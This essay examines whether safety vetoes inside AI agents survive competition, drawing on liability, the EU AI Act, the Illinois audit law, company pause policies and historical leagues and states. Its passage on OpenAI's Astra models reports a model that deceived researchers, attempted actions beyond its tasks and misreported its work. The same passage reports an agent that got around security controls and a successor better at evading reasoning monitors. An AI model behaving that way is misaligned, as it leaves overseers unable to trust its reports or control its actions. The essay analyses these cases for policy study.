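Suppose a law requires every purchasing agent to have a safety module that can block purchases. The module makes customers miss some good deals, but no vendor can win business by removing it. If agents without the module would have grown 5% faster each quarter, the law removes that advantage. Customers may still prefer to employ a human buyer, so overall sales of purchasing agents could shrink.

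Liability leaves the vendor free to drop the veto but makes bad decisions more expensive. In Sah and Stiglitz's six-member committee, with half of all proposals bad, requiring six approvals is better than requiring five only if a bad purchase loses more than about 35 times what a good one earns. Suppose a good purchase earns the agent's owner €1,000, and a bad one loses her €5,000 and does €45,000 of damage to other people. If she doesn't have to compensate them, the ratio is 5 and she should require five approvals. If she does, the ratio is 50 and she should require six. But if she has only €25,000 to lose before she goes bankrupt, her ratio is only 25 and she should still require five.

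Insurance can weaken this incentive or restore it. If the insurer charges the same premium whichever rule the agent uses, the owner can again ignore the damage to others. If the premium reflects the risk, it will be about €230,000 lower per thousand proposals when the agent requires six approvals instead of five. That saving is more than the roughly €150,000 the stricter rule costs her in missed deals, net of the bad purchases it prevents. The insurer would need a way to check that the veto was in use.

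Liability and insurance give owners a reason to prevent accidents, whether through vetoes or by other means. If a single well-trained model made as few bad purchases as a committee whose members can veto decisions, liability and insurance would give an owner no reason to keep the committee. A law that specifically required vetoes would still protect them.

A veto can also survive if a customer accepts fewer deals in return for a cautious agent, or if the vendor's owners accept lower profits. This is Friedman's exception for firms with outside funding. The veto lasts only while the customer or owners can and will accept the loss, and rivals can still sell agents without vetoes.

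### What the EU requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is a binding rule for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider can build some safeguards into the system and leave others to the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text and a short summary.

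The people overseeing the system must be able to monitor it and interpret its output, and must be aware that they may come to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a button or similar control.

These powers let a person intervene, but the system doesn't have to wait for consent. Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Each of them can therefore block the action by rejecting the match or not responding. The requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law.

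Article 14 of the EU AI Act protects human checks on an AI system, not vetoes that an agent's own parts hold over each other. A vendor might use a blocking module as one of its built-in safeguards, but it could also comply with a single model, a good control panel and a stop button. Article 14 may even weaken an internal veto, because the human overseer must be able to reverse the system's outputs, including a safety module's refusal if that counts as an output.

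### Which systems, and from when

The Act covers companies anywhere in the world that place AI systems on the EU market, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. But most of its duties depend on a system's purpose. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the high-risk fields. An agent that chooses office suppliers probably falls outside them, so Article 14 would not protect its safety module. The article would apply if the company used a similar agent to screen job applicants.

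It would not apply yet, because an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards for complying with the Act.

Until those dates, a vendor that builds in oversight takes on an expense that its rivals can postpone. We also have no record yet of how companies behave under Article 14, so the rule can illustrate the mechanism but can't show that the mechanism works.

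### An audit in Illinois

In July 2026, Illinois adopted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which places a check on the developer instead of the product. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that a developer of frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose models) must hire an independent auditor every year if it earned more than $500 million in the previous year. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement begins a year later. California and New York have similar laws, but they don't require such an audit.

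The auditor checks whether a company has followed its own published plan for managing catastrophic risks. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes these as incidents in which a model materially contributes to mass casualties or property damage, for example by helping with weapons or escaping its developer's control. An auditor could report that managers had ignored the safety team's decision to block a release only if the plan gave the team that power. The law therefore makes it harder for companies to break their plans unnoticed, but it may also encourage them to commit to less in those plans.

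The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company that has to hire an auditor, $3 million is about 0.6% of a year's revenue. If ignoring the plan let a company release a valuable model several weeks earlier, the fine alone would probably not deter the company, though bad publicity or angry customers might.

Like Article 14, the law does not protect vetoes between an agent's parts. The auditor would look at an internal module only if the developer's plan mentioned it.

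### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, released in September 2023, served as a veto over the company's own models. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company replaced this policy on 24 February 2026, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes. Semafor reported at the time, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

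The company's main reason was a collective action problem. The risk of catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do, and Anthropic argued that it would fall behind if it slowed down. An unofficial summary of its announcement, also called *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives the more practical reason that Anthropic might be unable to meet the stricter requirements alone. The summary cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that robust protection of model weights against states is "currently not possible" and will require help from the national security community. Anthropic now publishes goals and grades its progress instead of making hard commitments.

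An Anthropic employee defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The employee pointed out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A reader on LessWrong doubted that this had been clear. The reader quoted an earlier essay's statement that developers would delay "if needed", and thought it would be odd to read this as "unless other groups are not also delaying".

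If the policy had this escape clause from the start, competition triggered a condition in the promise rather than breaking it. Either way, Anthropic gave up a veto over its own products and cited its rivals as the main reason. This is good evidence that companies expect to lose by holding such a veto alone, but weaker evidence that they would lose, because Anthropic changed the rule before any rival had overtaken it during a pause.

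Some of the new goals involve serious work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company completed, almost three months early, an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards. But the company can miss a goal and still release a model, which the old pledge was meant to prevent.

### The model OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, without a rival's promise to do the same. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a report by *The Wall Street Journal* that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and attempted actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, saying that the model was not good enough at staying within its authorization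 or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

After discovering on 20 September that an agent had got around its security controls, OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models for 11 days. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*, the company then restarted training with cached web pages instead of a live internet connection.

The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, nearly two months after OpenAI held back the earlier version. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the new model beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI evidently remained competitive despite the delay. It also kept selling GPT-6 Astra throughout, so it was like the purchasing agent that refuses a new supplier and keeps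 a good current one.

It is less clear that the veto led to a safer model. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted by the blogger Zvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It was also better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. These comparisons are with the model already on sale, so GPT-6.2 could still be a large improvement on the version that OpenAI held back.

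OpenAI also had a commercial reason to stop GPT-6.1, because business customers do not want an agent that opens applications without permission and misreports what it did. We would learn more about vetoes and competition from a case where a company blocked a model that its customers wanted but that mainly endangered other people.

### Anthropic pauses anyway

On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of training for its next one from November to January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, and it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Johnson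 (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

Amodei called the company's delays costly, and six weeks is a large part of a lead of only a few months. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones. A competitor without this rule could start at once.

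Anthropic had first sold shares to the public on 19 November, so investors could react immediately. The share price rose, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, citing the *Financial Times*, puts the rise at 8%.

Anthropic's investors therefore did not punish it for pausing, at least that day. But the company's value had already fallen from $2 trillion to around $1.3 trillion since its first day of trading, and investors may have been reacting to something else. Some may have thought the pause made an expensive accident or a hostile law less likely. The real test of their tolerance will come if a rival releases a much better model during the pause.

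OpenAI's and Anthropic's decisions show that a company can use a veto without having promised to. But a manager can also decline to use a discretionary veto when competition is fiercest, which a pledge is supposed to prevent. In all these cases, managers blocked or delayed their own companies' models. The cases are relevant to selection between firms, but they give no direct evidence of whether a module inside an agent would keep its veto.

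### Competition at the next level up

Laws and company rules can stop competition from selecting against vetoes only among the agents or companies they cover. If a company fixes its own mix of agents, as in the earlier example of developers A and B, decisive agents can no longer displace veto-based ones inside it, but the company still competes with others. A law that binds every company in a country likewise leaves that country competing with other countries.

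Amodei's proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) follow this logic. He writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Anthropic was willing to do so in November, and he is asking for a law that would require it of every developer. Under his plan, regulators could block a dangerous model's training, its use inside the company, or its release.

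A US law protecting vetoes would leave American developers competing with Chinese ones. Mathur says Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind. If every generation of American models were delayed by six weeks and Chinese models weren't delayed, the American lead would disappear after four to nine generations. An agreement between the two countries could prevent this, but each government would have to trust the other to enforce it.

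Selection may well be weaker among jurisdictions. Few of them compete, so by the rough rule in *Fruit of Preterition*, chance could outweigh a small disadvantage. Governments also copy each other's laws more slowly than engineers copy code. A veto that carried a 2% disadvantage might therefore last longer under a national law than under a company policy. However, governments can also repeal a law because they fear falling behind, whether or not they are.

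### Leaving, splitting the product and using exemptions

A company can escape the EU's rules only by no longer selling there, because the Act applies to products sold in the EU wherever the company is based. Suppose a vendor earns 30% of its profit in the EU, and a required veto lowers profit by 5% wherever the vendor uses it. The vendor would lose 30% of its profit by leaving the EU and 5% by adding the veto everywhere. Selling a separate EU version with the veto would lower its profit by only 1.5%, plus the cost of maintaining two versions.

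Making a separate version for other markets adds little expense if the veto is a module that an engineer can switch off. European customers would then have agents with vetoes and their competitors abroad would have agents without them, so the competitive pressure would move from the vendors to their customers. Rules about how a company trains and tests its models are harder to confine to one place, since the company usually sells the same model everywhere. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues for this reason that the laws in California, New York and Illinois together amount to a national standard.

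Exemptions can make a law that requires vetoes ineffective, even if nobody repeals or breaks it. Suppose exempt vendors start with 10% of a market and grow 5% faster each quarter than vendors who must keep the veto. Their share would be about 18% after three and a half years and 67% after fifteen years, by which time most agents would no longer have a veto.

Whether an exempt developer can take over the market depends on what the exemption is based on. A small developer is exempt from the Illinois audit only until its yearly revenue passes $500 million, so it can't take over the market while exempt. But an exemption for a type of use doesn't end when a product succeeds. If the law covers only what a company releases, the company can keep its most decisive agents for its own work, which may be why Amodei wants rules for internal use.

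### When approval becomes a formality

A legally required human check can still stop very little. Claude Code's users approve nearly every prompt, and in the comparison that Hyrax describes, human testers blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands. These were software users rather than trained officials with legal duties, but the law also depends on individuals staying alert. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that oversight works only if the person has enough AI literacy, training and authority to recognise when something is wrong.

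The two-person rule for biometric matches should help, but only if the two people check independently. If each of them stopped 13.6% of wrong matches, together they would stop about 25%. If each stopped 80%, together they would stop 96%. But if the second person always copied the first, the rate would stay at 13.6% or 80%.

Competition gives deployers a reason to let the second check become a formality. A security company that scans stadium crowds for the faces of banned fans may lose contracts if each match takes five minutes to confirm, and the easiest way to speed this up is to have the second checker approve matches without examining them. The Act's preamble leaves some room for this. According to the passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, one of the two people may be the system's own operator, and the requirement should not be an unnecessary burden.

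Article 14 requires the two checks to be separate, so copying a colleague's answer would break the rule. But copying would be hard to prove, because an inspector would find two confirmations on file even if one person had copied the other.

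## What the history of states and organisations can show

Groups of people that share control have competed for centuries with groups that concentrate it, so their history might suggest how veto-based agents would fare. Richard Ngo compared unstable coalitions of subagents to countries that fall into dictatorship, and added that such countries tend to be overtaken by those that don't. If so, coalitions could be fragile and still be common, because competition would work against the ones that had collapsed.

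A commenter replied that this pattern is recent, with democracies dominant only since the eighteenth century, and may not last. The commenter expects democracies to lose their advantage once AI can do all office work, and perhaps most manual work, so cheaply that people can't live on the wages. Dictatorships might then overtake them. The reasoning seems to be that rulers with enough machines would no longer have to give millions of people something in return for their work.

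The disagreement is about why countries that shared power did well. If they made better decisions because more people could object, AI agents with several parts might have the same advantage. But if they did well because rulers needed willing workers, the advantage may not carry over, since an agent's safety module usually produces nothing that the other modules need.

Neither Ngo nor the commenter cited measurements. Democracies are also a poor model for veto-based agents, because most decide by majority. The main studies of competition among human groups compare other things, such as leagues with kingdoms or large states with small ones.

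### Why leagues of cities gave way to states

Around 1300, Europe had three new forms of political organisation: territorial states under a sovereign ruler, independent city-states, and leagues of cities. By about 1650, the leagues and city-states had declined. In *Institutional Selection in International Relations*, Spruyt (1994) asks why, using the Hanseatic League as his example of a league. The Hanseatic League had 160 to 200 towns and controlled most of northern Europe's trade.

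Spruyt argues that the league was weak largely because it could not bind its members. It had a parliament, but each town was responsible for carrying out the decisions. Attempts to agree on common coins, weights and measures failed, partly because some towns profited from keeping their own. French kings, by contrast, had cut the number of mints from about 300 to about 30 by the early fourteenth century.

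Each town could also decide for itself whether to ratify a treaty. In 1437, the Prussian towns refused to sign a peace treaty with England, but the league insisted that those towns were still entitled to England's concessions. When English negotiators in the next century asked for a list of member towns, the league refused because it feared England would make separate deals with them. Foreign governments therefore had good reason to distrust the league's promises.

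According to Spruyt, states displaced the Hanseatic League in three ways. They were better at mobilising their economies and waging war. Their rulers preferred to deal with other rulers who could commit their subjects, and at the Peace of Westphalia in 1648 the princes refused to recognise the league. Finally, towns left the league for the protection of a territorial ruler or declared themselves independent, while German princes copied the administration of territorial states.

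Each of these has a counterpart among AI agents. Customers could switch to a more decisive product. An online marketplace could require a binding answer to every offer within a second, which would shut out agents whose modules need longer to agree, even if they choose well. Vendors could copy a decisive rival's design.

A Hanseatic town's right to refuse was mostly a right to opt out. If it rejected a treaty, the other towns could still sign. The purchasing agent's safety module can't opt out, because the whole agent either hires a supplier or doesn't. The league's history is therefore better evidence about groups that can't enforce decisions on their members than about groups in which one member can block everyone.

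*The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (Abramson, 2016) describes a case that involved real vetoes. When the Swabian League, another group of German cities, fought a coalition of lords at Döffingen in 1388, some forty commissioners, each representing a city, had to consent to its manoeuvres. The league lost to a smaller army, partly for this reason. If each commissioner had independently agreed to a manoeuvre with probability 0.98, the league could have carried out only about 45% of those proposed.

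The league's defeat shows how badly unanimity can work when decisions must be fast, but leagues didn't always lose wars. Spruyt notes that a league of southern German cities had beaten both the Count of Württemberg and the emperor's forces in 1377.

He also acknowledges other causes of the Hanseatic League's decline, including new trade routes, better ocean-going ships and migrating herring. No single defeat ended the League. He doesn't think size alone explains why states won, since the Dutch Republic had only about as many citizens as Venice, and England had 40% of France's population. The Dutch Republic was a leading power of the seventeenth century even though its provinces were supposed to agree unanimously on war, peace and taxes, which makes it harder to argue that vetoes were the problem.

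### The long survival of small states

Many historians and social scientists have argued that cannon, fortifications and larger armies made war so expensive that only large states could survive. Abramson tested this claim with data on every European state between 1100 and 1790. He counted a political unit as a state if it could tax, had its own executive and was not under foreign military occupation.

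A few very large states raised the average size from about 33,000 square kilometres in 1400 to 71,000 in 1790, but the median fell from about 15,100 in 1100 to about 290 in 1790. Small states were also more likely to survive. Among states that had lasted a century, one larger than three-quarters of the others was about a third less likely to survive the next period than one larger than only a quarter of them. This relationship did not change as war became more expensive.

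Abramson's explanation is that rich towns could buy protection. Before the French Revolution and its mass conscription, a city with enough money could hire soldiers for a season and buy the latest weapons. To test whether towns caused small states to form, he used random temperature changes that affected cereal harvests, and so where towns could grow. Regions where towns grew for this reason ended up with more and smaller states.

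This supports one part of the commenter's reply to Ngo. The form of government that does best can depend on whether power comes from money, soldiers or willing workers, so a change in technology could remove an advantage that had lasted for centuries. This doesn't show that automation would favour dictatorship, because Abramson compared states by size, and a small state could have a single ruler or a council whose members all had to agree.

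Abramson and Spruyt also count different things. Abramson treats the cities of a league as separate states. When the Hanseatic League broke up, his data recorded no death for cities that stayed independent, such as Hamburg, although for Spruyt a form of organisation had disappeared. Similarly, if a purchasing agent whose parts could veto decisions split into a cost agent and a safety agent, a count of products would rise from one to two even though a veto-based agent had disappeared.

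Researchers disagree about what it means for a state to die. Valeriano and Benthuysen (2012), in *When States Die*, define it as the formal loss of control over foreign policy. Lemke, in *How States Die*, says that Somalia died in 1991, when its government collapsed, although no other country took over its foreign policy. Whether one kind of state dies more often than another can therefore depend on the definition.

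### Location and protection

A state's survival may depend more on its neighbours than on how it makes decisions. In *State Death in the International System*, Fazal (2004) studied how long states lasted, taking account of their power and alliances. States caught between two rivals were significantly more likely to die than others. Each rival fears that the other will seize the state between them, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. Power was only weakly related to survival.

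A veto-based product could disappear for a similar reason. If two large companies each feared that the other would buy the product's vendor, one of them might buy the vendor first and discontinue the product, even if customers liked it. An observer who recorded only the product's disappearance would wrongly count it as evidence against vetoes.

Fazal also found that violent state death almost ceased after 1945. In her book *State Death*, she attributes the fate of states largely to political geography and changing norms about conquest. These norms can protect weak states, just as a law can protect a veto, from the results of competition.

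Acharya and Lee (2018) go further in *Economic Foundations of the Territorial State System* and model the whole system of states as a cartel. In their model, rulers recognise each other's borders because this reduces competition in the "market for governance" and keeps tax revenues high. If they are right, we can't treat the present number and variety of states as the result of open competition.

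### Clan extinction in New Guinea

Anthropologists have measured selection among much smaller groups. In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) used ethnographers' records of conflicts among clans in New Guinea to test whether competition between groups could spread customs that help the group as a whole.

In *The New Guinea Puzzle*, Turchin cites figures showing that between 1.6% and 31.3% of clans went extinct in each 25-year generation, depending on the ethnic group, with a median of 16.7%. Among the Mae Enga, one of the best-documented groups, the rate was 18%. A clan typically went extinct when it lost a war and its members scattered to live with relatives in other clans.

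Even at these rates, a useful custom would spread slowly. Suppose 10% of clans have a custom that fully protects them from extinction, while 16.7% of the other clans go extinct each generation. If offshoots of surviving clans of both kinds fill the empty places in proportion to their numbers, the custom takes about 24 generations, or 600 years, to reach 90% of clans. A custom that only halves the risk of extinction, from 20% to 10% per generation, takes more than 900 years.

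These calculations assume that clans never copy a successful neighbour and that refugees take up the customs of the clan they join. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003) consider the second assumption plausible because people tend to conform and groups punish those who don't. Two of these researchers worked on the original study. They acknowledge that the New Guinea records contain little evidence about which customs helped clans survive, so we can't tell whether clans that required more consent lost more wars.

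Richerson and colleagues think the Nuer and Dinka, cattle-keeping peoples of what was then southern Sudan, are a more informative case. Nuer marriage payments helped maintain larger tribal systems, which could send more fighters into disputes. The Nuer expanded rapidly at the Dinka's expense in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and absorbed many Dinka families. Researchers can at least connect a custom to an advantage in this case, but the custom was not a veto and this is only one pair of peoples.

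Turchin also notes that clans in New Guinea often disappeared but groups that shared a language rarely did, and the island still has more than 1,000 languages. Clans mostly fought others that spoke the same language, so their wars could not select for one language over another. Similarly, competition among AI vendors could be fierce without selecting for or against vetoes, if all the competing products had them.

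### Cases that point in different directions

Several institutions that required unanimity, shared control or limited their leaders have fared very differently. In the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, a single deputy could end a session of parliament and cancel its decisions, and between 1772 and 1795 neighbouring powers divided up the country. NATO also decides by consensus, but it has lasted since 1949 and grown from 12 members to 32. Worker cooperatives often last at least as long as conventional firms, so they seem to be rare mainly because few people start them. According to research that Spruyt cites, England's cheap borrowing, which economists have linked to Parliament's power over the Crown, let it wage war at considerably lower cost than France.

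Anyone could support either side by choosing among these cases, which also differ in what the check does. A Polish deputy could stop the state from acting at all, Parliament could stop the Crown from breaking its promises to lenders, and most cooperatives give members votes rather than vetoes.

### Whether the comparison with AI agents holds

AI agents differ from human groups in ways that could make selection stronger or weaker:

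| Point of comparison | States, leagues and clans | AI agents | Effect of the difference on selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of independent cases | Few leagues, which influenced one another | Many versions, but few underlying models | Stronger if versions fail separately |
| Survivorship bias | Short-lived groups leave few records | Developers seldom publish failed designs | None, but outsiders may misjudge its strength |
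| Speed of replacement | Decades or centuries | Weeks to years | Stronger in any given year |
| Fidelity of copying | Partial | Exact, if the copier has the files | Stronger |
| Losers imitating winners | Common but slow | Fast, through redesign | Weaker, because products change before they fail |
| Whether the veto caused the failure | Hard to establish | Testable by switching the veto off | Weaker, because designers can act on test results first |
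| Protection by outsiders | Recognition, alliances and norms | Some laws, contracts and company rules | Stronger wherever no rule applies |
| Whether parts could leave | Towns and clan members could | Modules usually can't | Weaker, because fewer agents break up |

These effects work at different levels, so they don't cancel out neatly. For instance, faster replacement strengthens selection among products, while easier redesign gives developers more influence.

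### Speed, copying and redesign

Political competition has been slow even at its most intense. Works in Progress' *The entrepreneurial state* describes data on the populations of 2,206 European cities between 800 and 1850, combined with maps of which states controlled them. The average state with at least one city survived for less than a century, whereas customers can replace a software product in days.

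If a decisive design spread among purchasing agents exactly as the protective custom spread among clans, but with a round every three months instead of every 25 years, the same 24 rounds would take six years instead of 600. Vendors can also redesign their products, so vetoes could become rare even sooner, without any vendor going out of business.

In a redesign, the designers' beliefs matter more than the products' actual performance. Designers would remove vetoes just as quickly if they wrongly believed that vetoes were losing them customers. A league of cities could not have changed its form so easily, because merchants, town councils and courts had adapted to the old arrangement. Failure therefore had more influence on which forms survived, as Hannan and Freeman's theory of rigid organisations predicts.

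Less successful human groups also typically adopt only some of a more successful group's traits, and competition between groups may not explain which ones, as Santana, Patel and colleagues (2016) pointed out in a commentary on this kind of theory. A developer can copy an agent exactly, so a veto that had nothing to do with the agent's success would spread with it more easily than a custom that had nothing to do with a group's success would spread between human groups.

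Developers can also leave out the module with the veto, whereas a prince could not copy a neighbour's army without the taxes and officials needed to support it. Selection can therefore act on a single module of an AI agent more easily than on a single institution of a state.

### Counting cases and finding causes

Spruyt's account depends heavily on one league. Other leagues, such as the Rhenish and Saxon leagues, traded in the same region and faced many of the same rulers, so if a change in trade routes weakened five of them, counting five separate failures of shared control would be misleading.

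AI agents could create the same illusion with much larger numbers. A vendor might have 10,000 copies of a purchasing agent in use, all built on one language model. If a flaw in that model caused them all to fail on the same day, that would be only one piece of evidence about the design. Different versions that succeeded or failed independently would be much more informative. With thousands of them, chance would matter less than it did among a dozen leagues.

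Famous cases can also mislead. Abramson found the effects predicted by earlier theories of war only in the small set of states scholars had used to build those theories. He also had to add small principalities, church lands and city-states that were missing from the digital maps, because leaving them out would have biased his results.

The equivalent gap for AI is in designs that never reach customers. Suppose developers test 20 veto-based agents and release only the best one, which sells well for five years. Outsiders would see one successful veto-based agent but not the 19 that failed the developers' tests. Customers might have liked some of those rejected designs.

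Developers have a great advantage over historians because they can test an agent with its veto on and off, whereas nobody can rerun the battle of Döffingen with a majority of commissioners in charge. However, a short trial could easily miss the rare ruinous contract that the veto is meant to prevent.

Poland shows how hard it is to identify the cause without such a test. Its parliament's veto made reform difficult, but the country also lay between powerful rivals, which Fazal's results suggest is dangerous however a state governs itself. Those neighbours helped to preserve the veto because it kept Poland weak. A rejected supplier could similarly exploit a purchasing agent's veto by feeding its safety module false reports about competitors. A simple comparison of agents with and without vetoes would record the lost deals but might not reveal who caused them.

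### Protection and exit

After Westphalia, recognition by other states helped Hamburg, Bremen and Lübeck remain independent, although the rulers of those states had refused to recognise the Hanseatic League, to which the cities belonged. Outsiders can therefore affect whether a group or its members survive by choosing which to recognise. A certificate that covered only complete AI agents, rather than their parts, would have a similar effect.

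Few rules currently protect vetoes inside AI agents, so these vetoes are less secure than weak states have been since 1945. This would tend to strengthen selection against agents with vetoes, at least where the vetoes put them at a real disadvantage. Protection can also weaken when its providers change their minds, and only some states have outlasted their protectors.

Leagues were easier to break up because a town could leave for a territorial ruler who offered better terms. But each town could also resist the others by threatening to leave. A safety module inside a program normally can't leave to join another agent, or threaten to. A break-up is therefore less of a risk to its veto than it was to a league, but the module depends more on whoever controls the code.

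If developers let agents copy and separate their own parts, those parts might leave more readily than a Hanseatic town, which had to find new protection and trading privileges if it left the League.

### Which inferences carry over

The most useful lesson from the Hanseatic League is that a group whose members can back out after a deal is an unreliable partner, and others may charge it more or refuse to deal with it. Suppose the purchasing agent's safety module can cancel an order after the supplier has spent €500 preparing it, and does so for one order in ten. The supplier then expects to lose an average of €50 on each order it accepts, and will probably raise its prices. The module can keep its veto without causing this problem if it must use it before the agent places the order.

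A veto can make an agent a better partner if it stops the agent from breaking promises. A legal module that kept the agent from withholding payments it owed would help suppliers trust the agent, much as lenders could trust an English government whose ruler needed Parliament's consent. It therefore matters a great deal to an engineer which decisions the veto covers and when the module must use it.

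The battle of Döffingen supports the narrower inference that requiring many members' consent is especially harmful when opportunities pass within minutes. The evidence from New Guinea clans supports the inference that competition removes a trait only if the competitors differ in it. Neither inference depends on anything specific to soldiers or clans, so both should apply to software. The effect of requiring consent could still differ greatly in size, because software modules can exchange messages in milliseconds and commissioners on a battlefield could not.

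We can use the figures measured for clans and states to check whether an argument about group selection is plausible for people, but we can't use them to estimate how many years a veto-based agent would last. The rate of 16.7% per generation reflects how often clans fought and how easily their members could find new homes. The average lifespan of a European state depended on armies, marriages and inheritance.

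We can't use the share of leagues that disappeared as the probability that veto-based agents will disappear. We don't have an unbiased list of leagues, most of their members had something other than a veto, and several other changes also affected them. Ngo's claim about dictatorships has a similar problem. Many of the territorial states that displaced Spruyt's leagues were monarchies, so someone who began counting in 1300 instead of 1800 might have concluded that concentrated power usually wins.
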